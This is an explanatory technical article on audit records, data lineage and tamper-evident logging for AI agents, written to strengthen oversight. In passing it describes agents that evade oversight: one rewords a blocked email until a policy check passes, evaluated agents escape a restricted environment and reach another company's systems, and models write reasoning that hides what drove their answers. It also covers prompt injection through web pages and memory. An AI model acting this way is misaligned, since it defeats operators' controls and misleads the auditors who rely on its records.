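# Audit trails and verifiable data lineage for keeping AI agents within trust domains

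## What an agent audit trail and a trust domain are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can request external functions, such as a database query or an email service, and act on the results. An audit trail is an ordered set of records, each describing one action or data transfer, from which an outsider can reconstruct and check what the agent did. A trust domain is the set of systems, data and identities that one authority governs under one policy, and that authority checks what crosses the domain's boundary. An agent that reads a company's confidential files and can also send email can send their contents outside the company's trust domain within seconds. The company needs some way to stop the email, or at least to establish afterwards what led to it.

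### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The code around it, called the harness, handles everything else an agent does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness governs what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, how results come back and when the run stops.

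*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is only structured text that gives a function's name and arguments, for instance the shell tool with a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

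Every prompt and tool call therefore passes through the harness, which makes it the obvious place to keep a record. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. The harness records the request to such a tool and the reply, but not what the tool's operator did with the data in between.

The prompt doesn't serve as a record either. A model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the accumulated prompt with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that the harness cannot read. Anyone who wants to know later what the agent read at a given step needs a separate record that the harness wrote during the run.

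### An email that disclosed too much

Suppose a company's AI support agent answers a business customer's query. The agent reads a page on an outside website, pulls confidential customer records from the company's database, drafts an email, gets an employee's approval and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed too much. *Auditable Agents* by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) opens with a close variant of this case.

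An auditor investigating the complaint asks what happened, which data was involved, who authorized it, whether the company's rules allowed it, and whether the record can be trusted.

A record of what happened should include blocked attempts as well as the sent email. Nian and colleagues imagine that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check stopped it, and the agent then changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record holds only the database query and the sent email, a reviewer can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

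The question about data is whether the disclosed detail came from the database, the web page, or something left in the agent's memory from another customer's case. Authority passes through several steps: a customer asked, an employee approved, and the agent acted with an account's access rights, perhaps through a third-party add-on that nobody on the support team chose. What the approving employee had on screen also matters.

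The record can show whether the rules allowed the email only if it includes the facts those rules depend on. Suppose the company forbids any outside message after the agent has read customer data, unless a redaction step has run first. Nian and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for rules of this kind: compliance, violation, and a case that the record leaves undecidable. If the event records have no field for redaction, adding more of them won't show whether the email complied.

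People may question whether the record is accurate, because the company that runs the agent usually runs the log too and may have reasons to change it after an embarrassing disclosure. Nian and colleagues based five measurable dimensions of auditability on similar questions.

### Provenance and data lineage

Answering the question "on which data" requires both provenance and data lineage, which are related. Provenance is where a piece of data came from and who or what produced it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), the guide to the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standards, says people use provenance to judge whether data is reliable. The provenance of a customer record might consist of the database, the employee who entered the record and the date. Data lineage is the chain of steps that leads from source data to a given output. In the support case, it runs from a database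 row to a query result, the prompt, the draft, the approved text and finally the email.

The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends that organisations trace where data originated, log its path through an AI system, and keep these records in a signed ledger that accepts additions but no edits.

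The model is the hard step to trace in that path. In an ordinary reporting system, a programmer can identify the input columns behind each output column. A language model has no such clear mapping, since any passage in the prompt may have influenced any sentence of the reply. The harness can show that the web page and, say, forty customer records were in the prompt when the model wrote the draft, but that alone doesn't establish which of them shaped the sentence that caused the complaint.

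Guidance from the NSA and its partners says that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. By that rule, the email is confidential because customer records went into the prompt, even if none of their text appears in the email. The rule is safe and simple to apply, but it would stop an agent that has read a single confidential record from sending anything to anyone outside, even a harmless note that the office closes at five.

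### Trust domains, broad and narrow

The broad idea of a trust domain closely matches what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary calls a *security domain*, which is a domain that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority. In the support case, the customer database, the harness and the employees' accounts are inside the company's domain, while the website and the recipient's mailbox are outside it.

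Data crosses the boundary twice, with a different danger each time. The incoming web page, which nobody at the company has vetted, may contain a prompt injection. This is text that an attacker plants in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction, such as an order to include the full customer file in the next email. The danger with the outgoing email is disclosure. A company that checks only outgoing data leaves its agent open to manipulation, though that check can still catch the resulting leak.

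A trust domain's boundary need not follow the edge of the organisation. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, draws it much closer to the model. It divides an agent's surroundings into an input world that is treated as untrusted by default, a protected core that holds the model's reasoning and memory, and an output world of tools and recipients. Tool results belong to the input world even when they come from the company's own tools. The design requires a check on every passage between zones, and the paper observes that most current agent frameworks leave these passages unguarded.

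"Trust domain" has a narrower meaning in two widely used technologies. In SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to software services, a trust domain is the set of identities that trace back to one root of trust, the top-level signing authority. In Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a trust domain is a virtual machine that the processor's hardware isolates from other software, including the cloud provider's. Both are useful building blocks, but below, "trust domain" always has the broad sense of one authority and one policy.

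The SPIFFE specification contains a warning that also applies to the broad sense of trust domain. A service with the role "admin" in domain A is not an admin in domain B, even if both domains use the word. A also should not release a customer's data merely because B asserts that the customer has logged in, because an attacker who controls B could make B assert that about anyone. Likewise, once an audit record leaves the domain that produced it, it is a claim by that domain, and the recipient has to decide what would make the claim credible.

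### Hashes and digital signatures

Two cryptographic tools provide most of the answer. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Even a small change in the original message changes the fingerprint, as NIST (2015) explained when it released the SHA-3 hash standard. The older SHA-256 function, for example, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A thousand-page contract also yields 64 characters. NIST's *Hash Functions* page requires, among other properties, that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

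If the harness stores one hash of the email when the employee approves it and another when the email is sent, comparing the two shows whether the text changed in between.

A hash does not identify who computed it, so an administrator who rewrites the stored email can also replace its hash. A digital signature addresses this problem because the signatory produces it with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, and the signatory cannot easily disown it later, a property NIST calls non-repudiation.

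A signature proves less than it may seem to. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to sign what agents produce, even when the models, the tool responses and the network may be malicious. The scheme still depends on the software that observes and signs the output, the secrecy of the signing key, the registry that admits organisations, and the program that verifies signatures. If the observing software records something false, the signature is still valid, and any output it fails to record can't be verified.

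Engineers therefore call a well-protected record tamper-evident, meaning that someone can still alter it but a later check will detect the change. Protecting the order of a series of records requires additional methods, such as hash chains, which bind each record to the one before it.

### Logs, monitoring, audit trails and blocking checks

People often use these terms as if they meant the same thing, and a company that has one may believe it has the others.

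Developers write debugging logs to find faults in their own software. They choose the contents for convenience and may change the format or delete old entries whenever they like. NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, but under its definition an *audit trail* must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from the start of a transaction to its result. An entry recording that the agent called the customer database at 14:02, without the query or the rows that came back, satisfies the definition of a log but doesn't show an auditor which records the agent read.

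An audit trail also has to include people's decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with approvals, waivers and responsible owners. They note that in many organisations this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and investigators struggle to assemble it into one timeline. Their proposed trail covers a model's training, release and monitoring. Nian and colleagues point out that it does not cover a running agent's individual tool calls, retries and hand-overs, which are the events that would decide the support case.

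Live monitoring helps the operator while the agent runs. For example, a dashboard may show an unusual number of database queries and raise an alarm, and a person may then stop the agent. This doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence or protect it from editing. Nian and colleagues conclude that the observability tools they reviewed address neither responsibility nor the integrity of the evidence.

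A blocking check acts on a tool call before the harness runs it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model's decision and its effect in the world, and argues that enforcement is possible only there. Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute for this check. In one set of results the paper cites, agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, followed planted instructions in roughly 24% of cases, and in nearly twice as many when the attackers reinforced the wording.

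The same paper describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI was evaluating agents in July 2026 in an environment without direct internet access. The agents used a permitted software package server to communicate with one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws and exposed credentials to reach another company's production systems. Their operator had intended a much tighter limit than the environment could enforce.

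An audit is still necessary when checks can block an agent's actions. If a check had stopped the support agent's email, someone would still want to know why the agent tried to send it. The check might also have let the email through, and the complaint would still have arrived.

### Proof afterwards and refusal beforehand

The same event records can serve both purposes. After the complaint, the auditor uses them to prove what the agent read, who approved the email and which text went out. Before the email leaves, a program can refuse to send it because the records show that confidential data entered the prompt and that the recipient is outside the trust domain. If the data has labels listing who may read it, the program can check the recipient against those labels and block the tool call.

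Checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis, a firewall that intercepts each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a signed record. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The detection results are less reliable than the timing, because the 48 attacks were a small, hand-picked sample and the developers ran the tests themselves.

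A refusal has to come within moments, but the company can base it on records that outsiders have no reason to trust. Proof can wait for days but has to convince a customer, a court or a regulator with no reason to take the company's word. A system built only for refusal may keep no record that could serve as proof. For example, AgentSpec and AGrail, two enforcement tools that Nian and colleagues examined, hold a run's history in working memory and write no durable audit record.

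## What an agent's record contains and where it is captured

Even if a harness logs every tool call the support agent makes, an auditor may still be unable to decide whether the email broke a rule. That depends on which facts each entry holds and where in the system the harness writes it.

### Five measures of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues split auditability into five dimensions and give each one two metrics.

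| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields present for those actions. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the run's phases that the record shows. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. |
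| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle either way. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until the record reveals it. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions with a full chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. *Attribution chain depth*: average number of links recovered. |
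| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | *Integrity strength*: 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed. *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole record. |

Suppose the support run contains five policy-relevant actions. The agent fetches the web page, queries the customer database and tries to send a first email, which a policy check blocks. An employee then approves a second draft, and the agent sends it. If the log omits only the approval, the action coverage rate is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose also that an auditor needs five fields per action (tool, arguments, result, time and caller), but the database entry has only the tool and the time. If the other three entries are complete, record fidelity over the four logged actions is (1 + 0.4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.85. A log that recorded only the name of the tool for every action would have perfect coverage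 but very low fidelity.

The same run has four phases: gathering data, the blocked attempt, approval and sending. With the approval missing, phase coverage is 3/4 and the gap burden is one step. Nian and colleagues use both numbers because a phase coverage of 0.9 can result from one missing step or from a missing phase of 1,000 steps.

A run counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds the company has set. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, have no threshold because they measure how much work an audit takes, not whether it is possible. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds and have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

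The coverage metrics divide by the number of actions or phases that occurred, so a company can compute them only when it knows that number from another source, as in a test run with known steps. In live use, it cannot tell from the log whether a missing approval was never given or was given but not recorded.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company prohibits emails to outside addresses after a query to the customer database unless an employee has approved the text. The log shows a database query at 14:02, a blocked email at 14:04 and an email to an outside address at 14:07, but it has no field for approval.

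Two histories fit these entries. In one, an employee read the second draft at 14:06 and approved it. In the other, the agent reworded the email until it passed the policy check, and nobody approved it. Both produce the same log, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened.

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* generalizes the point. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let s₁ to sₙ be all the steps whose entries could help to decide it, including any approval steps. Write R(s) for the set of fields that the log preserves about step s. An auditor can decide the rule only if

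F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

Every required field must appear in at least one relevant entry. If the approval field is in F but in none of the sets on the right, the condition fails and the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". That is the entire proof, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep.

Logging ten times as many tool calls would not make this rule decidable, because the condition does not mention the number of entries. Every other rule that depends on approval is undecidable too. If the company has eight such rules and three of them refer to approvals, its decidability rate cannot exceed 5/8, or 62.5%.

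The proposition is a little stricter than real auditing, because an auditor could clear an email to a colleague without looking at approvals. It also covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. It doesn't cover a ban on disclosing "information that could identify the customer", because applying that ban requires a judgement about the text.

Existing logs often lack the relevant fields. Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent runs through an automatic rule checker (cited in Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With generic rules, the checker caught most attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it could not detect that someone had authorized a risky step.

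### The fields of an event record

A more complete design comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Each event record has eight fields that follow an action from the model's proposal to its result. For the email that the support agent finally sent, with invented details, a record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | Record 5 of the session; 14:07:12 UTC; hash of record 4 |
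| Intent | Call the email tool with recipient ana@client.example and the text of the second draft |
| Policy verdict | Rule "outside email after customer query", version 12: escalate to a person |
| Approval | Employee 0417 at 14:06:40; the text on the employee's screen; the employee's signature over that text and recipient |
| Execution | Request to the mail service: sender support@company.example, same recipient, same text, no attachment |
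| Effect | Mail service accepted the message and returned a message number |
| Context | Web page (address and hash); result of the database query in record 2 (40 customer rows, with hash); production environment |
| Code | Hashes of the harness, the email tool's wrapper code and the installed add-ons |
| Delegation | None, since no other agent passed on the task |

The record has separate fields for intent and execution because ordinary code runs between them. If a faulty wrapper added a second recipient to a message, the model's proposal would look harmless and the leak would appear only in the execution field. The effect field holds the mail service's reply, which is better evidence than the agent's own statement that it sent the message.

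The approval field includes what the employee saw, because an employee who saw only a two-line summary has not approved the full email. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since any software could write a name into a text field. The hashes under context let an auditor check whether a saved copy of the web page matches what the agent read, even if the site has since changed. When one agent works for another, the delegation field identifies the requesting agent, the matching record in that agent's log and the limits of the authority it passed on.

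Separate fields also make searching easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated runs and then searched for the evidence. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, one of them correct, while a lookup on the policy field returned only the correct entry. A text search for the delegation behind a destructive action returned 13 entries, one of them correct. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature audit product.

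These eight fields don't include everything a company needs to enforce a trust boundary. The record shows that forty customer rows were in the prompt, but not that they are confidential or that the web page came from an untrusted source. Shah and Kathrotia add confidentiality and integrity labels to every input and output. They also record the person or organisation responsible for the action, and how many times the agent has used a given approval. A program that has to block an email before it is sent particularly needs the labels.

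### Formats that other organisations can read

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a model call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. Both documents are marked "Development", so the fields may still change.

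OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, versions 1.38 to 1.41 added details of tool calls, a span for retrieving documents, a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning, and conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Version 1.37 had renamed the field for the model's provider. Yet OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tools follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep their current version as the default. An auditor who combines logs from two tools may therefore find the same fact under two names.

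Spans of this kind hold timestamps, component roles and tool-call numbers. Shah and Kathrotia found that they have no fields for trust and sensitivity labels, the number of times an agent has used an approval, or what a summary left out. A harness could add these fields and still send the records through the same tracing infrastructure.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format designed for audits from the start. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The seven types of action include tool calls, decisions, delegations and escalations to a person.

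One mandatory field indicates whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards can list an email as permitted without showing that any check took place before it was sent. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Sharif requires one record of the authorization decision before an action such as sending a message, and another of the result.

The draft has twelve mandatory fields but puts human interventions, such as a person's approval, in an optional one, so a log could conform to the draft without showing whether the agent followed the company's approval rule. To protect privacy, the draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and replaces them with hashes. An auditor can't read the recipient's address from the hash of a tool call's arguments, so a company that wants to check rules about recipients must keep the original text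 in a separate store and link it to the record.

Sharif's draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current revision expires in February 2027, and IETF rules allow others to cite it only as "work in progress". One competing individual draft is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which first appeared on the IETF's site in May 2026. It concentrates on linking intent, delegation, authorization and execution when several systems each write part of the record.

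### The agent's own account and the tool gateway

A model that writes its own log may misreport what it read or why it acted, and if it is following instructions planted in a web page, those instructions may also influence what it logs. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have harness code write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify, even though having the agent write the record is the simplest method.

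Sharif permits agents to record themselves only at the two lowest of five trust levels, and recommends an independent recorder for the other three. AGTP-LOG, another individual draft at the IETF, has the log's operator sign each entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold. These measures make the record independent of the agent, but not of the company. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, which is doubtful if the company whose email caused the complaint also runs the recorder.

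A tool gateway is a program between the agent and its tools. One example is Aegis, the firewall from the previous section (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). The firewall extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including nested ones, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. Its record includes the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision, and it distinguishes blocked calls from those held for a person to review. In the support case, the gateway would have recorded both the blocked email and the approval.

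Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Catching all 48 attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, even if the attacks had been a random sample. At the measured false-alarm rate of 1.2%, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls would be wrongly stopped about once.

Microsoft describes a similar gateway for MCP tools that also inspects each tool's output before the agent receives it. Its policy checks took less than a millisecond in internal tests. That figure covers only the time to evaluate the rules, while the Aegis measurement also includes the time to extract the text, scan it and make a network round trip.

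A gateway records the calls and the replies but not what the harness does between them. If the disclosed detail came from another customer's case and had been in the agent's memory for a week, the gateway would record the email containing the detail but not how the detail got into the prompt.

### Eight transfers of state in the harness

To close this gap, Shah and Kathrotia treat the harness as a set of stores with data moving between them. The working context is the prompt the model sees, together with the KV cache, where the server running the model keeps its intermediate calculations on that prompt. Session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, databases and mailboxes. They identify eight kinds of transfer and have the harness write a record at each.

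An *observation* brings outside content into the working context, as when the support agent fetches the web page. The harness records the source, a hash of the text, the labels and the tool call that returned it. It must not take the source from the text, because an attacker can write anything there. In the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line defeated a naive source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that requested it prevented this.

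*Context assembly* loads instruction files, tool descriptions and stored memories into the prompt. The record contains a hash of each and lists which written rules have a control that enforces them. Without a control, a rule such as "never email customer files" is only advice to the model. In a 2026 study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, Yan found no matching control for 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files studied.

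*Compaction* replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Suppose the customer wrote early on that replies must not include a billing address. If the summary omits that instruction, the agent may disclose the address even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that compaction methods kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The record for this transfer lists which constraints and identifiers the summary kept, and points to the full transcript.

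A *memory write* stores information for later runs, and *consolidation* merges or updates existing entries. A web agent studied by Zou and colleagues read one manipulated product page, saved the attacker's instructions and later recalled them on other websites, which shows why both operations need records. The record of a memory write identifies the passages the new entry came from. For consolidation, the harness records which old entries were merged or withdrawn, because merging can lose the labels that show where a claim originated.

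An *action* changes the environment. For each action, the harness records the tool, its arguments, the approval behind the action, and how many times the agent has already used that approval. Without that count, an agent that restarts after a crash could send several emails under one approval.

A *rollback* returns the agent to an earlier state after something goes wrong. The harness may restore the files and shorten the transcript while the server still holds cached calculations from the abandoned steps. Zhang and Yang tested this on seven families of openly available models, and the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. The rollback record therefore links the restored files, transcript and memory to a particular cache. Commercial model services often hide their cache, in which case the harness can record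 only that the cache's state is unknown.

When an agent *delegates* a task to another agent, the harness records the task, the labels on the accompanying data and the permissions passed on. A program can use this record to check that the receiving agent gets no permission the sender lacks.

### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of this recorder in Python and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless but included approved privileged actions, summaries and clean rollbacks that a crude check might flag. The other 120 contained planted faults, 20 from each of six types: injected instructions with a forged source, constraints dropped during compaction, memories that had lost the limits on their use, approvals reused after a rollback, rollbacks that left the cache in place, and delegated agents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled tainted data.

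| Records available | Faulty runs detected (recall) | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style spans raised so many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, which made approved and unapproved actions look alike. Simple checks on the transfer records, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary, missed only ten faulty runs. In all ten, compaction had lost a constraint when paraphrasing text but had not dropped any identifier that a program could look for. A model added to compare meaning caught eight of them.

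Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see which ones helped find the faulty step. Without the links between inputs and outputs, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fields. A tool-call log contains nothing about the server's cache, so by Proposition 1 no checker could use it to decide whether a rollback had reset the cache. The design of the test therefore guaranteed that the log would be insufficient for those 20 runs. The 98.3% shows that the fields work for the faults they were meant to catch, but not how many faults they would catch in a live system, which Shah and Kathrotia have yet to test.

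The delay and storage figures depend less on the choice of faults. Over 20,000 recorded transfers, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records. These figures exclude the model-based checks, which take far longer, and the stored originals that the records point to. For an agent that works from screenshots, the originals for a thousand transfers could take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

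### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or call a tool. This seems clearly worth keeping, since it may contain the only stated reason for an action. In July 2026 an international group of AI developers, government institutes and academics advised agent developers to log these reasoning traces. Their list of what to log included the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

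Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately record only the action the model proposed, not its reasoning. They argue that reasoning traces differ between providers and model versions and may expose private data or intellectual property, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Sharif's draft takes a middle position by including an optional hash of the reasoning. The hash can later confirm that a text someone produces is the original, but an auditor can't learn the reasoning from the hash if nobody kept the text.

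The written reasoning also may not reflect what drove the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint to the answer in a prompt. Models usually gave the hinted answer, though they would often have answered differently without the hint, and then justified it on other grounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The review also describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, which means some of the computation never appeared in the text.

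Other results are more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, though a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. It also notes that some model families are much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others.

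In the support case, therefore, a mention of the web page in the reasoning would be a useful lead, but the lack of one would prove little. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 50% chance that the page influenced the email, and that the model mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it occurred and never when it didn't. If the reasoning does not mention the page, the probability falls only to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%.

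Where contracts and privacy rules allow it, a company has good reason to keep the model's reasoning in a restricted store, labeled as model output. It shouldn't release an email based on that reasoning. Even if the model writes that the draft contains no customer data, the context field still shows forty customer rows in the prompt.

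## Making alterations detectable: hash chains, Merkle trees and outside anchors

A record with every field an auditor needs is of little use if the company can rewrite it without being detected. After the complaint about the support agent's email, someone with access to the log could edit the database entry to show 4 customer rows instead of 40. They could delete the blocked first attempt, or reorder two entries so that a late approval seems to come before the email. They could also remove everything after a certain point, which is called truncation, or keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator, which engineers call forking or equivocation.

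### One record, one sequence of bytes

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a record, but the same facts can be written as different bytes. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, a program may write the fields in any order, a number as 1 or 1.0, and an accented letter in either of two encodings. If one program saves a record and another reads it and saves it again, the hash may change even though nobody altered the data.

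Canonical serialisation prevents such false alarms by allowing only one byte sequence for each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format, with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. Their recorder stores the full content of each event, such as the text of an email, separately from the protected log, which holds a small record with the hash of that content. An auditor can then check the log without reading customer data.

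### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the entire previous record, including the hash stored there. Each stored hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy version with three digits shows how the links work. Multiply the stored previous hash by 7, add 13 times the record's content, add 5, and keep the last three digits. Anyone could forge this toy hash in seconds, which is not true of SHA-256. The first four records of the support run, each reduced to a single number, then look like this:

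| Record | Content | Previous hash stored in it | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web pages fetched | 1 | 000 | 018 |
| 2. Customer rows read | 40 | 018 | 651 |
| 3. Emails blocked | 1 | 651 | 575 |
| 4. Number of the employee who approved | 417 | 575 | 451 |

The hash of record 2, for example, is 7 × 18 + 13 × 40 + 5 = 651.

If an administrator changes the 40 to 4, the hash of record 2 becomes 7 × 18 + 13 × 4 + 5 = 183. Record 3 still contains 651, so a program that checks the chain reports a break between the two records. Swapping two records also causes a break, as does deleting record 2, because record 3 would then follow record 1, whose hash is 018.

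The administrator can repair the broken link by writing 183 into record 3. That changes record 3's hash to 299, so 299 has to go into record 4, whose own hash becomes 519. Every link then matches again. The only remaining trace is the last hash, called the head of the chain, which was 451 before the change. Someone reading the repaired file can detect the change only if they noted 451 earlier.

The newest record has even less protection because no later record contains its hash. The administrator can change employee 417 to 418 in it without breaking a link. The administrator can also delete records 3 and 4 from the end, and the shorter chain will still pass every check.

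### Signatures and keys that change with every record

If the harness signs the head of the chain, an administrator who can edit the file without having the private key can still compute the hash 519, but can't sign it. However, the harness needs that key for every new record, so the key often sits on the same machine as the log, and an attacker who takes over the machine gets both.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, solved part of this problem by changing the key after every record. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method. The logging machine first shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted server. For each record j it then does the following:

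1. It adds the record to the hash chain, which gives a new chain hash Yⱼ.
2. It computes a message authentication code (MAC) over Yⱼ with the current key Aⱼ. A MAC is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of itself, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Hashes are infeasible to reverse, so an attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds A₅₀₁ on the machine but can't recover A₅₀₀ or any earlier key. The attacker can delete old records but can't forge replacements. The trusted server can compute every key from A₀, so it detects the gap when it next examines the log. A closing record lets the server distinguish a finished log from one that was cut short.

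Records written before a break-in remain protected even when the attacker controls everything on the machine. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity in a November 1997 technical report.

Records written after an attacker captures the machine have no such protection. The attacker can then write any entry with a valid code, as Schneier and Kelsey point out. If an attacker captured the support agent's harness at 14:05, an auditor could still rely on the record of the database query at 14:02, but not on the record of the email at 14:07. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their agent recorder. Cryptography also can't stop an attacker from deleting records. Preventing that requires hardware that nobody can erase, such as write-once disks or a paper printout.

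The method also assumes that the machine was trustworthy when logging began, but a company that wants to mislead its customers controls the log from the first record. The server that checks the MACs also has the keys to create them, so its result convinces only people who trust the server.

Signing has to happen quickly, because an attacker may alter an entry between the event and its signature. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for logs of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. Its logger, Nitro, computes an authentication code for each entry inside the core of the operating system and immediately overwrites the key. Nitro also encrypts the codes it stores alongside the log. An older system, KennyLoggings, stored them in readable form, so an attacker could delete the latest entries and restore an old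 code as if it were current.

Busy systems can also lose log entries before the logger protects them. In seven stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an existing tamper-evident logger, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. When the researchers added their cryptography to a fast logger that had none, it lost between 10% and 52%, which suggests that signing and buffering need to be designed together. Nitro also improved performance by 10 to 25 times under stress and by 2 to 10 times on more ordinary workloads. An agent that makes a few tool calls a minute does not put this much load on its logger, but the losses matter to a company that also records everything the agent's server does at the operating-system level.

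### Merkle trees and short proofs

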